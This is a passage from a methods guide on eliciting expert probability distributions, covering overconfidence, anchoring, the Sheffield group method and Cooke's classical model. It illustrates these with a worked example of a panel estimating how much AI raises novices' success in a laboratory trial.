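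The effect could be serious in an uplift panel. If the facilitator set bins up to 100%, a single chip in the bin from 60% to 65% would commit the expert to a 5% chance that AI multiplies the success rate more than eightfold. The virologist might place it there only because leaving half the board empty looked wrong. O'Hagan also warns that experts arrange chips to make a pleasing shape. For these reasons, the Sheffield framework's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles, though its software supports all four formats. The SHELF package needs only trivial changes for use with a single expert, and its developers updated the software in April 2026.

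### Same quartiles, different tails

Three points do not determine a curve. The Sheffield software can also fit normal, gamma and lognormal distributions, among others, and two of them may agree on everything the expert said while disagreeing on the outcomes that policymakers fear most. A lognormal distribution fits the virologist's revised answers about as well as the Beta does:

| | Beta(3, 17) | Lognormal |
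|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | 9.2%, 13.8%, 19.6% | 9.3%, 13.8%, 20.5% |
| 95th percentile | 30% | 36% |
| 99th percentile | 37% | 54% |
| Chance of a rate above 35% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

With a control rate of 7%, a rate of 35% means a fivefold uplift. The analyst's choice of curve has more than tripled the probability of such an uplift, with no further input from the expert. Automatically selecting the best-fitting curve won't solve this problem, because differences of half a percentage point at the quartiles are far smaller than the expert's own imprecision.

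The Beta stays between 0 and 100%, and updating it after the trial takes only addition. But its upper tail is thin, and experts sometimes make very large errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that experts' percentage errors on questions with known answers have very fat tails. A log Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavier tail and can match the same quartiles, but it gives a chance of more than 1% that over 100% of novices succeed. The simplest solution is to show the expert both columns and ask which chance of a fivefold uplift is closer to her view. If she can't say, the analyst should run the trial's analysis with both curves.

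### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

The imagined virologist widened her range when she saw its consequences, and most real experts probably should too. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) compared experts with novices using two groups, each expert on one topic and novice on the other. They recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals, and asked everyone 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry. For each question, participants gave a low and a high value between which they were 90% sure the answer lay.

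On questions that called for a percentage, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' intervals 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. On questions that called for a quantity, such as a number of students, the figures were 43% and 36%. The experts knew more, in that their intervals were closer to the right answers, but on the percentage questions their intervals were also narrower, which roughly cancelled out the advantage. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, and the students expected the experts' intervals to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

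For an uplift panel, this means a virologist's median is useful but her range is suspect. She is also in a similar position to the professionals, who knew their industry but did not regularly estimate figures about it. She knows cell culture but has seldom had to forecast how many of a hundred beginners would succeed.

People who do make such estimates for a living haven't always done better. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of foreign exchange forecasts in which 90% intervals from both experts and novices contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Closer to biosecurity, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked epidemiologists and public health specialists about rates of infectious disease, and ecologists about populations of marine invertebrates. Across three studies with 79 participations, 80%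 intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. This shortfall is much smaller, and the question format may be part of the reason. However, in the elicitation exercise reported in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), every expert gave ranges that were too narrow on 11 questions with known answers.

Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the tests themselves. O'Hagan points out that researchers who pick facts from reference books may favour surprising ones, which a sensible interval will often miss. He also thinks that experts who fear being proved wrong may give ranges that are too wide. Neither point seems able to explain the gap between 90% and 44%, but both are reasons not to treat 44% as a universal rate.

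Part of the problem is that people may hear "90% sure", or any other high percentage, as "very likely". O'Hagan asked people on a course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, others a time they were "almost sure" to beat. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people give the same range whichever high percentage they are asked for. He therefore objects to using 95% ranges to set the width of a prior, and prefers quartiles.

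### What reduces overconfidence

Good calibration seems to come from feedback. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research on why some professions judge their own accuracy well and others badly, and reports that experts tend to be well calibrated only where they receive consistent, detailed information about their errors. Expert bridge players, for example, get this feedback after every hand. Nobody who judges AI uplift has had comparable feedback, because so few trials have produced results to learn from.

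Training experts before the session is a less proven substitute. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which professional auditors estimated account balances. The auditors' 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time, far better than usual, and their 50% and 80% intervals were if anything too wide. But the researchers had trained the auditors in detail, let them revise their answers and had no comparison group, so the training, the revisions or the auditors' daily work could explain the result. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, conclude that the standard advice on training grew out of good practice and that no formal study has shown training and feedback to work within the main protocols. The few experiments on feedback that they found used undergraduates. They suggest practising on questions both from the experts' field and from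 neutral subjects such as sport or weather, because nobody knows which works better.

There is more experimental evidence that the form of the question matters, though the effects are modest. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment in which people who gave a single 80% interval were more overconfident than people who gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each at 90% confidence. Thinking about each bound separately probably brings more evidence to mind. The paper also cites a 2007 study in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. If uplift experts show the same pattern, that is a reason to ask for quartiles, which bound the 50% interval. The analyst can then set the width of the distribution from the interval where people are least overconfident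 and use the fitted curve to estimate the tails.

The studies of epidemiologists and ecologists tested another variation, a four-step question in which experts choose their own limits and then state how confident they are that the limits contain the truth. It did better than a three-point version without the confidence rating. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

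The roulette method, in which people spread probability over bins, also once seemed to reduce overconfidence. In earlier experiments, people who used it produced wider 90% intervals, which contained the true value more often, than people who stated an interval directly. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that participants were putting probability into bins they believed impossible, simply because the bins were there. They ran ten preregistered studies in which people made predictions about, for example, the results of football games or the preferences of other respondents. A randomly assigned group then filled in bins, and everyone rated their confidence in their prediction on the same scales. In one study, participants could also bet on their predictions.

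Filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident. They think dividing up the probability reinforces what people already believe. The participants were members of the public, and the studies measured confidence in a best guess, not the quality of a fitted prior. The wide distributions that roulette produces may therefore still be useful, but their width is only weak evidence that the expert has seriously considered being wrong.

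Many facilitators ask the expert to argue against her own estimate: "Suppose the rate turns out to be 3%. What happened?" The evidence on whether this reduces overconfidence conflicts. Hu and Simmons list several earlier experiments in which considering alternatives did reduce it. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* reports two experiments with general knowledge questions in which neither counterarguments nor hypothetical bets helped much after people had given their first estimates. Automatic stretching helped more. The researchers multiplied the width of the person's initial range, then asked for the distribution again over the wider range.

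These results count slightly against two steps of the worked example, the £10 bet and the imaginary report of a rate of 38%, because both resemble the techniques that did poorly. The case for using them to reduce overconfidence rests mostly on facilitators' experience. But a bet also helps explain what a quartile is, and asking for a reason against an estimate may show whether the expert has understood the question. The answer "They would all have stopped attending" shows the facilitator that the expert is counting dropouts as failures, as the question requires.

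### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that shifts later estimates towards itself, whether or not it is informative. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Anchoring has held up better than many findings of that period. The Many Labs project of 2014 repeated 13 psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people and again found strong anchoring effects.

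O'Hagan showed that the number in a probability question can anchor people's answers. Over four years, he asked roughly 180 people on ten courses about the number of Muslims in England and Wales at the 2011 census. Half gave the probability that it was above 8 million and then the probability that it was above 2 million, and the other half answered in the reverse order. On average, those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, and this pattern appeared in every course with one small exception. O'Hagan randomised the question order, but his participants were not a random sample of any population.

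Anchoring is a disadvantage of the probability method if the facilitator chooses the cut-offs. For example, asking "How likely is it that AI at least doubles the success rate?" suggests doubling to the expert. In bisection, the expert supplies every number. O'Hagan expects the anchoring effects of the expert's lower and upper limits to roughly cancel out when she picks the median.

Mandel and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask for limits before a best estimate. In three online experiments with 550 adults in the final samples, participants estimated percentages and gave either their best estimate first or their limits first. The order made no reliable difference to the width or calibration of the ranges in any experiment, although giving the best estimate first should have narrowed the ranges if people anchor on it. In the first experiment, the ranges averaged 42 points for one group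 and 43 for the other. After the researchers rescaled the ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the true value between 62% and 67% of the time.

Giving limits first did make the best estimates slightly more accurate. In the first experiment, the average error was 20.5 points for people who gave limits first and 22.1 for people who started with the best estimate. Only one of nine separate comparisons was statistically significant, though pooling the experiments gave a small positive effect. Asking for limits first is therefore worth doing, since an elicitation needs the limits anyway. But it seems to protect against overconfidence less than protocols assume, at least among members of the public answering general questions.

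Experts estimating AI uplift may anchor on published figures. An expert who has just read about the 4.16-fold gain on computer-based tasks may start from four and adjust downwards. One who remembers the Active Site AI arm's 5.2% may start there and adjust upwards for better models. Righetti's rise of ten percentage points is another possible starting point, although it is an assumption rather than a measurement. We can only guess from the general experiments on anchoring how strongly these figures affect estimates.

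A previous trial's result should influence the expert, unlike the number on a rigged wheel. It becomes a harmful anchor if it moves her further than its relevance justifies, which an outsider can rarely detect. The dossier has to include such results, but the organisers can keep headline risk figures out of a session about a trial. The facilitator can also ask her to explain her adjustment: "You started from 5.2%. Which of the five tasks would a newer model change, and by how much?" Asking this is sensible, although no experiment supports it.

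The extension method also contains an anchor, because the expert hears "Suppose 7 in every 100 finish" just before she estimates the AI arm. The method depends on this condition, so it can't be removed. During the pilot, organisers could start some people at 3% and others at 13% and see whether the two groups draw different curves. If they do, the panel's estimates of uplift partly reflect the facilitator's starting value.

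### Why stretching the intervals afterwards is a crude repair

If experts' ranges are too narrow, an analyst could widen them all before fitting the priors. The first difficulty is that the right amount of widening differs between groups. Suppose experts' errors follow a normal distribution around their best estimates. Then 90% intervals that contain the truth 44% of the time, as in the experiment with students and IT professionals, would need to be 2.8 times as wide. For 80% intervals that contain it 68% of the time, as among the epidemiologists and ecologists, the factor is 1.3.

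The virologist's revised range was 4.4% to 30%. On a scale that keeps rates between 0 and 100%, the smaller factor widens it to about 3% to 36%, and the larger factor widens it to about 0.5% to 70%. The 3% to 36% range is still useful, but the wider one cuts the prior weight from 20 participants to two or three, which leaves the analyst little better off than with a flat prior and no panel. The virologist's answers don't show which factor is right for her.

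A uniform correction also stretches the range too far for an expert who has already widened hers in response to feedback, and not far enough for one whose range was extremely narrow. Experts who expect the correction may narrow their ranges to compensate. Stretching also leaves the median unchanged, so it doesn't help when an expert has anchored on a benchmark score and her whole distribution is too high.

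A correction based on the expert's own record avoids some of this. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes statistical models that measure a person's biases by comparing past estimates with the true values, then adjust new estimates accordingly. Such a model could change the median as well as the width. But it needs past estimates, and hardly any virologist has a record of forecasts about novices in laboratories. Without one, the better option is to stretch the range and return it to the expert, as in the experiments where stretching worked. The virologist would see 3% to 36%, place her median and quartiles again, and say which of the new values she believes.

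## The Sheffield method: one distribution agreed through discussion

Other specialists would probably give different figures from the virologist's. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines several specialists' opinions through discussion. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield, and their package contains forms, slides and software for every step.

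### Preparing the workshop

Temperament matters when choosing the experts because they have to talk to one another. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan recommends four to eight people who will listen to each other. An expert with very fixed opinions, however eminent, may contribute better by sending written judgements for the others to consider. O'Hagan also advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member, because pressing them to speak up causes discomfort and rarely achieves much.

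The organisers send the experts a draft of the evidence dossier and ask them to add anything it lacks. An online course teaches the experts to make probability judgements, but organisers can't assume they will take it, so the facilitator still needs to run a practice question. In *Pain score distribution* (Watts, Hamoodi and colleagues, 2026), an exercise to plan a trial of elbow surgery, only one of seven surgeons opened the online training. In 2014 O'Hagan led a one-day workshop for the UK Department of Health on how common long-term illnesses would be among people over 85 in 2035. Its five experts spent the whole morning on training, practice and evidence, and started on the first real question at 14:15.

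Two forms structure the day and record it. The first lists the participants and their expertise, conflicts of interest and training. The facilitator fills in the second for each quantity, from the agreed definition to the final curve. It records the arguments but not who made them, which should make it easier for participants to be frank. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling* (Hicks, Colson and colleagues, 2025), an assistant takes these notes and runs the software so the facilitator can concentrate on the experts.

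### What the group is asked to agree on

Experts usually still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, and O'Hagan thinks a distribution they were pushed into accepting would have no clear meaning. The facilitator therefore asks them to agree instead on what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing everyone's private judgements and listening to the discussion.

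RIO gives more weight to the better arguments and can disregard a figure that came from misreading the question, whereas an average gives each expert's curve a fixed weight. RIO's distribution can even fall outside the range of the individual ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes a workshop for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. For two of the five quantities, the three experts agreed on a distribution with more probability on low values than any of them had given alone, because the published data persuaded them to lower their upper limit.

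Experts don't have to share the same beliefs to agree on a distribution for RIO, the rational impartial observer. An expert can leave the workshop still believing that 30% of novices would succeed, while accepting that RIO would settle on about 16%. For the European Food Safety Authority's *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides*, a facilitator explained to seven experts that they were not looking for an average or a compromise.

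O'Hagan also argues that the final distribution represents RIO's beliefs, whereas the output of a formula represents nobody's. This is only a partial answer, because the panel decides what RIO believes, and RIO will therefore share any bias that all the experts have.

### A worked example

Suppose the virologist and three other invented experts estimate the AI arm's success rate in a repeat of the Active Site trial. The other three are an instructor who teaches undergraduate lab work, a researcher who has watched novices use chatbots, and an evaluator who tests new AI models on biology problems. The facilitator asks all four to assume that 7 in 100 novices would finish with only the internet.

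Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit. The facilitator then announces the lowest and highest limits given, 1% and 65%, and asks whether anyone now thinks their own range is too narrow. The instructor raises his upper limit from 20% to 25%. The experts then give medians and quartiles, and the software fits the curves.

| Expert | Limits | Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Fitted curve | Chance of a rate below 10% | Chance of a rate above 25% |
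|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 2% to 35% | 9%, 14%, 20% | Beta(3, 17) | 29% | 11% |
| Instructor | 1% to 25% | 6%, 9%, 13% | Beta(3, 27) | 57% | 1% |
| Chatbot researcher | 2% to 30% | 8%, 12%, 17% | Beta(3, 20) | 38% | 6% |
| AI evaluator | 10% to 65% | 29%, 38%, 47% | Beta(5, 8) | under 1% | 84% |

The facilitator shows all four curves on a screen without names. Three overlap and the fourth is far to the right, so she first asks what explains the gap. The evaluator reminds the group that a 2026 model got the cloning advice right, so if bad advice caused most of the 2025 failures, good advice could prevent them. The virologist and the instructor reply that beginners fail because of contamination, clumsy technique and missed sessions. The chatbot researcher adds that many novices won't use the better advice, since many in the 2025 trial's chatbot arm never uploaded an image. The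 instructor admits that he started from that arm's 5.2% completion rate and made almost no allowance for newer models.

Under O'Hagan's checklist for this stage, the facilitator should let the discussion run as long as it produces new ideas, draw in quiet members and stop people from arguing aggressively. She should also remember that an argument doesn't become twice as strong because two people make it. Here, the point about clumsy technique counts once, although both the virologist and the instructor made it.

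For the group judgement, the facilitator changes the question format. She picks three success rates and asks what probability RIO would give to the true rate being below or above each. She doesn't ask for RIO's median because the experts would probably haggle over their own medians. She chooses 10%, 18% and 25%, expecting answers of 20% to 30% at each end and about 60% in the middle. She avoids a middle value likely to get the answer 50%, because that is too easy to say without thinking. O'Hagan rejects this format for private judgements because of anchoring, but thinks it is safe once the experts have heard many numbers. That is plausible, though he offers no experiment to support it.

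| Chance that the rate is | Average of the four curves | Group's first answer | Group's final answer | Fitted Beta(2.5, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 18% | 61% | 70% | 60% | 59% |
| Above 25% | 26% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

The group's first answers almost exactly match the virologist's own curve, which gives 29%, 69% and 11%, and show almost no sign of what the evaluator said. The facilitator has also averaged the four curves. Like Watts and his co-workers, she keeps the average to herself and uses it to check whether the group has become more certain without good reason. She asks what anyone said that would lead RIO to give only a 10% chance to a rate above 25%.

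Nobody has shown that bad advice was unimportant in 2025, so the group doubles that figure to 20%. It stays below the average because the evaluator had no answer to the point about novices ignoring advice. The group lowers the chance of a rate below 10% to 25% because the instructor has conceded that his estimate was too low, but goes no lower because better models can't stop people from missing sessions. It puts 60% in the middle because a RIO would lean towards the two people who have taught beginners but still take the evaluator's argument seriously.

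The software fits Beta(2.5, 12), with a median of 16%. The facilitator explains that this implies a 57% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate of 7%, and a 13% chance that it lowers it. The prior weight is 14.5, lower than the 20 for the virologist alone, which seems right for a panel that disagreed.

The evaluator objects that the curve leaves only a 3% chance of a rate above 38%, his own median. The virologist replies that everyone who completes the sequence must pass cloning, so a rate above 38% would require more than 38% to pass cloning, and only 16% did in 2025. The group keeps the curve. The evaluator still expects about 30% but agrees that an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would believe something close to the fitted distribution. The record should include his objection and the reply. It should also note that a lognormal curve fits the three answers about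 equally well but gives a 6% chance of a rate above 38%, so that the analyst can try both.

Leaving out such an exchange weakens the record, as O'Hagan found with his own 2014 workshop. The group gave a 20% chance that the quantity would exceed 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately put that chance below 25%. He questioned the figure and the experts gave reasons for keeping it, but neither is on the form. He concedes that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the final judgements are defensible.

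### Elicited priors in clinical trials

Medicine has the most experience with such priors, because some diseases are too rare for a large trial. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) reviews published elicitations and reports that eight of 14 publications on rare diseases combined the experts' views through discussion. Drug companies also use such priors for more common diseases. Besides the Novartis asthma study, the reading list on the SHELF website includes a 2018 paper on the method's use at GlaxoSmithKline.

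One trial of a rare disease shows the whole process, from the experts' meeting to the final result. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015) describes how specialists prepared a trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, can cause infertility and cancer. The team wanted to know whether a safer drug, mycophenolate, worked nearly as well. A conventional trial would have needed 513 patients in each arm, and recruiting them would have taken well over 30 years. The team planned for 40 children in total.

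Fifteen doctors met for two days. They practised by estimating the share of pink blocks in a jar, then watched their prior change as volunteers drew samples. Each doctor completed a questionnaire alone and checked the resulting curves with a statistician. In the discussion, those with the most extreme answers spoke first. The group had a night to reconsider its answers and settled them the next morning. The method differed from SHELF in that the doctors were asked for their own shared opinion rather than that of a rational impartial observer, and a majority was enough to settle it.

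The group's first prior for the remission rate on cyclophosphamide carried as much information as data from five patients, but its prior for the difference between the drugs was equivalent to 39 patients in each arm. The doctors had been even more certain about the difference until they saw how many patients their prior was equivalent to. An uplift panel might instead be more certain about the baseline than about the difference, because it could have data on novices without AI but none on the newest models.

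The organisers then showed the doctors a similar trial, mostly in adults, with 70 patients in each arm. Before revealing its results, they asked how relevant it was to children. Based on the doctors' answers, the 70 patients on cyclophosphamide counted as only 12 when added to the prior for that drug. An uplift panel could also judge how relevant an earlier trial with older models is, and should do so before seeing the results.

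The children's trial eventually recruited 11 patients. The table shows the prior combined with the results in *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa*, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Remission within six months | Prior | Trial | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | 74% (51% to 86%) | 4 of 5 | 75% (57% to 86%) |
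| Mycophenolate | 71% (45% to 85%) | 4 of 6 | 71% (51% to 83%) |

The trial's report concludes that the results, combined with prior opinion, indicate similar remission rates. That is fair, but the doctors believed much the same before the first child enrolled, and data from 11 patients could hardly have changed the answer. A carefully stated prior with a little data is still better than nothing for a doctor who must choose a drug now. A government that wanted independent evidence of AI uplift would have more reason to be dissatisfied with such a result.

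Researchers have also used SHELF to decide what should count as success in a trial. *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention* describes a workshop on how much a score for autism symptoms must change to matter clinically. The experts first rated two cases to check that they understood the scale the same way. An uplift panel could similarly grade two invented laboratory results against the pass mark.

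### Dominant members, pressure to agree and the facilitator

A senior or forceful member can pull the group towards one view. SHELF guards against this by collecting private judgements first, so that everyone, including the facilitator, can see how far the group has moved and towards whom. Williams and her co-workers provide some evidence on whether this works. Their three experts answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then as a group. The group's errors correlated strongly with those of two experts (0.80 and 0.86) and hardly at all with the third's (−0.14), and they concluded that no single person dominated. But O'Hagan warns that two like-minded experts can dominate a group together, and the correlations fit that explanation just as well. Any such dominance did no harm in this case, because the third expert had the worst scores.

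Pressure to agree can also make a group too certain. In the motor neurone disease study, the group's distributions tended to be narrower than those produced by combining the individual curves with a formula. The experts could have learned from each other or become overconfident. The elbow surgeons did not narrow their views in this way. For the typical pain score a year after a total elbow replacement, the middle half of their agreed distribution covered 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, a wider range than six of the seven surgeons had given alone. Watts and colleagues still list groupthink as a possible limitation. RIO should relieve some of the pressure, since nobody has to give up an opinion, and O'Hagan reports that his groups have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution. A critic could take that record as a sign that people give way too easily.

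Much of this depends on the facilitator. O'Hagan calls for an experienced one, but the SHELF website suggests that an untrained person who follows the documents carefully could do a competent job. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measures how facilitators influence a group, so the question remains open. In the elbow study, the lead author ran the sessions, had written the dossier and was himself an elbow surgeon. A facilitator who works on AI risk would be in a similar position on an uplift panel. Outsiders could use the forms to check her work afterwards, but not to find out which quiet member she failed to call on. An organiser could reduce the risk by hiring a statistician with no stake in AI policy and having someone else write the dossier.

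Skipping steps to save time may also affect the result. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* lists the difficulty of scheduling a meeting among the drawbacks of group methods. For this reason, the three neurology experts gave their private judgements at home. They later said that the explanations at the meeting had been useful, so some of their initial differences may have come from misunderstandings.

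### Does discussion make the answer more accurate?

On the ten test questions, the group did better than any of its three members on all three measures that Williams and colleagues used. For example, the average squared error of its medians was 18.8, compared with 24.7 for the best individual. This seems to be the first such test of SHELF's accuracy, and it involved one small group. The group also had a second attempt at each question, with a facilitator present to explain it, so discussion may not account for all of the group's advantage. The same study compared SHELF with Cooke's method, with mixed results.

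Broader research suggests that discussion can improve group estimates. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) reports a laboratory experiment with 100 people, in which the average of four groups' agreed estimates was significantly more accurate than the average of 5,180 individuals' initial estimates. Without deliberation, accuracy did not improve substantially. These were single estimates from members of the public, so the experiment is only weak evidence on whether experts' ranges are the right width. Hanea and her co-authors conclude from studies of the IDEA protocol that discussion usually improves a group's judgements.

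An organiser who wants evidence of a particular panel's accuracy could have the group answer some questions with known answers, as the neurology study did. Ten questions would take hours and reveal only large errors, but most panels include no check at all.

### When to stop short of one distribution

Because the evaluator was alone in his view, a single curve could give his argument some weight in its upper tail. Suppose instead that two experts agreed with him and two with the chatbot researcher. A compromise curve centred on 25% would peak at a rate that neither side expects. The researcher's curve gives a 6% chance that the rate is above 25%, and the evaluator's gives a 16% chance that it is below 25%. After hearing two good arguments, RIO would expect either a low rate or a high one.

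If the two sides disagree about a fact, such as whether novices will follow detailed advice, the facilitator can ask for one distribution assuming they will and another assuming they won't, and ask how likely RIO would think each possibility is. The analyst can then combine the two distributions or run the trial's analysis with each. Williams and her co-workers also accept that a divided group may produce two distributions. Hanea and her co-authors note that later descriptions of SHELF include averaging as a fallback when the experts can't agree, but an average used here needs a label so that nobody mistakes it for an agreed view.

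The facilitator should also stop if the experts are answering different questions, for example because one is thinking of the trial and another of a real attacker. She then needs to settle the definition and collect the private judgements again. The group hasn't finished if an expert says that the curve misrepresents what an impartial listener would believe and the others can't answer the objection. If time runs out first, the organisers can publish the individual curves and the reasons for them, without a group distribution.

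## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested accuracy

The Sheffield panel decided by argument how much to believe the AI evaluator, whereas Cooke's classical model would use a test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed the approach with two colleagues in 1988. The organisers pool the experts' distributions, weighting each by the expert's score on the seed questions. The experts only have to agree on the scoring rule, which they accept before seeing any scores.

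Testing experts makes sense because reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) cites a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records, but not how well they answered test questions.

### Scoring calibration

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and every target question. Target questions are the ones the study needs answered, such as the AI arm's success rate. The three percentiles divide the range of possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert in effect assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is calibrated, the true answers to many seed questions should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions.

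The calibration score measures how far the observed proportions stray from the stated ones. With *M* seed questions, and shares s₁ to s₄ of the true answers in the four intervals, the analyst calculates

r = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

An empty interval adds zero to *r*. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, *r* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value of *r* or higher, which is the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's percentiles are right.

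Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. Expert A's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, and expert B's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3.

- For A, r = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) = 0.89, and the score is 0.83.
- For B, r = 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.0751 − 0.3244) = 15.0, and the score is 0.0018.

B is not an unusually bad expert. Four of her ten 90% ranges contain the truth, close to the 44% that McKenzie and colleagues found among experts on percentage questions. The score drops quickly as more answers fall outside the ranges:

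| True answers in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 6 | 0.0018 |

Differences between high scores on this scale mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that the best possible score with ten questions is 0.83. A perfect 1 would require half an answer in each outer interval, so it takes at least 20 questions. In their example, two experts give identical ranges, but one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39 only because four of the second expert's medians happened to match the truth exactly. They also show that the chi-squared approximation is poor with ten questions. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke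 (2022) accepts that ten seed questions can reveal only gross differences, but defends that number as a compromise that keeps the session short. The difference between A and B is large enough for ten questions to reveal.

### Information, the cut-off and the weights

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also measures information, or how concentrated a distribution is. For each question, let u₁ to u₄ be the shares of the whole plausible range that the four intervals cover. The information score is

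I = 0.05 ln(0.05/u₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/u₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/u₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/u₄).

The information score is zero when an expert spreads her probability evenly over the whole range, and it grows as her percentiles move closer together. Suppose A is the virologist from the Sheffield example and B is the AI evaluator. For the AI arm's success rate, the virologist's three percentiles are 4%, 14% and 30%, and the evaluator's are 18%, 38% and 61%. On a range from 0 to 100%, the virologist scores 1.02 and the evaluator 0.50.

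For percentages, the analyst can fix the range in advance. Otherwise it runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, with 10% added at each end, so each expert's information score depends partly on the others' answers. The score also depends on how an expert distributes probability within an interval, as well as on the interval's width. Hanea and Nane calculate that an expert who gives percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as one who gives 40, 50 and 60, because the first puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

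An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off the weight is zero. The analyst then divides each product by the total so that the weights sum to one. Suppose B's ranges on the seed questions were narrow and gave her twice A's average information:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
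| Average information on the seeds | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

B's higher information score barely affects the product. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Cooke designed the product this way so that experts cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

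The theoretical purpose of the cut-off is to ensure that an expert can maximize her expected score over a long run of questions only by stating what she really believes. Theory doesn't determine where to put the cut-off, and Cooke describes three customs. Some analysts use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01. Others set it low enough for everyone to keep some weight. Others try each expert's score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the pooled distribution the best product score on the seeds, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In a common variant, called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of her average, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less there.

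The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' curves:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …

The software draws each curve by spreading the probability evenly within each of the four intervals. The results for the virologist and the evaluator follow.

| Weights | Median success rate with AI | Chance of a rate above 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 31% |
| All on the virologist, who passed the test | 14% | 5% |
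| All on the evaluator, if their test results had been swapped | 38% | 57% |

Weighting experts by their answers to ten questions on other subjects can therefore raise the prior probability of a fivefold uplift (35%, against 7% without AI) from 5% to 57%. This change is justified only if experts who do well on those ten questions also know more about uplift.

Real panels produce equally lopsided weights. Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that invasive species carried by ships had done to the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than one in 100 million. Two received weights of 65% and 35%, and the other seven received no weight. The resulting median estimates were similar to those from equal weighting, but equal weighting produced 90% ranges that were on average 34% wider. Across 33 studies, only 87 of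 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. In 15 of these studies, one person received all the weight when the analysts used average information scores.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

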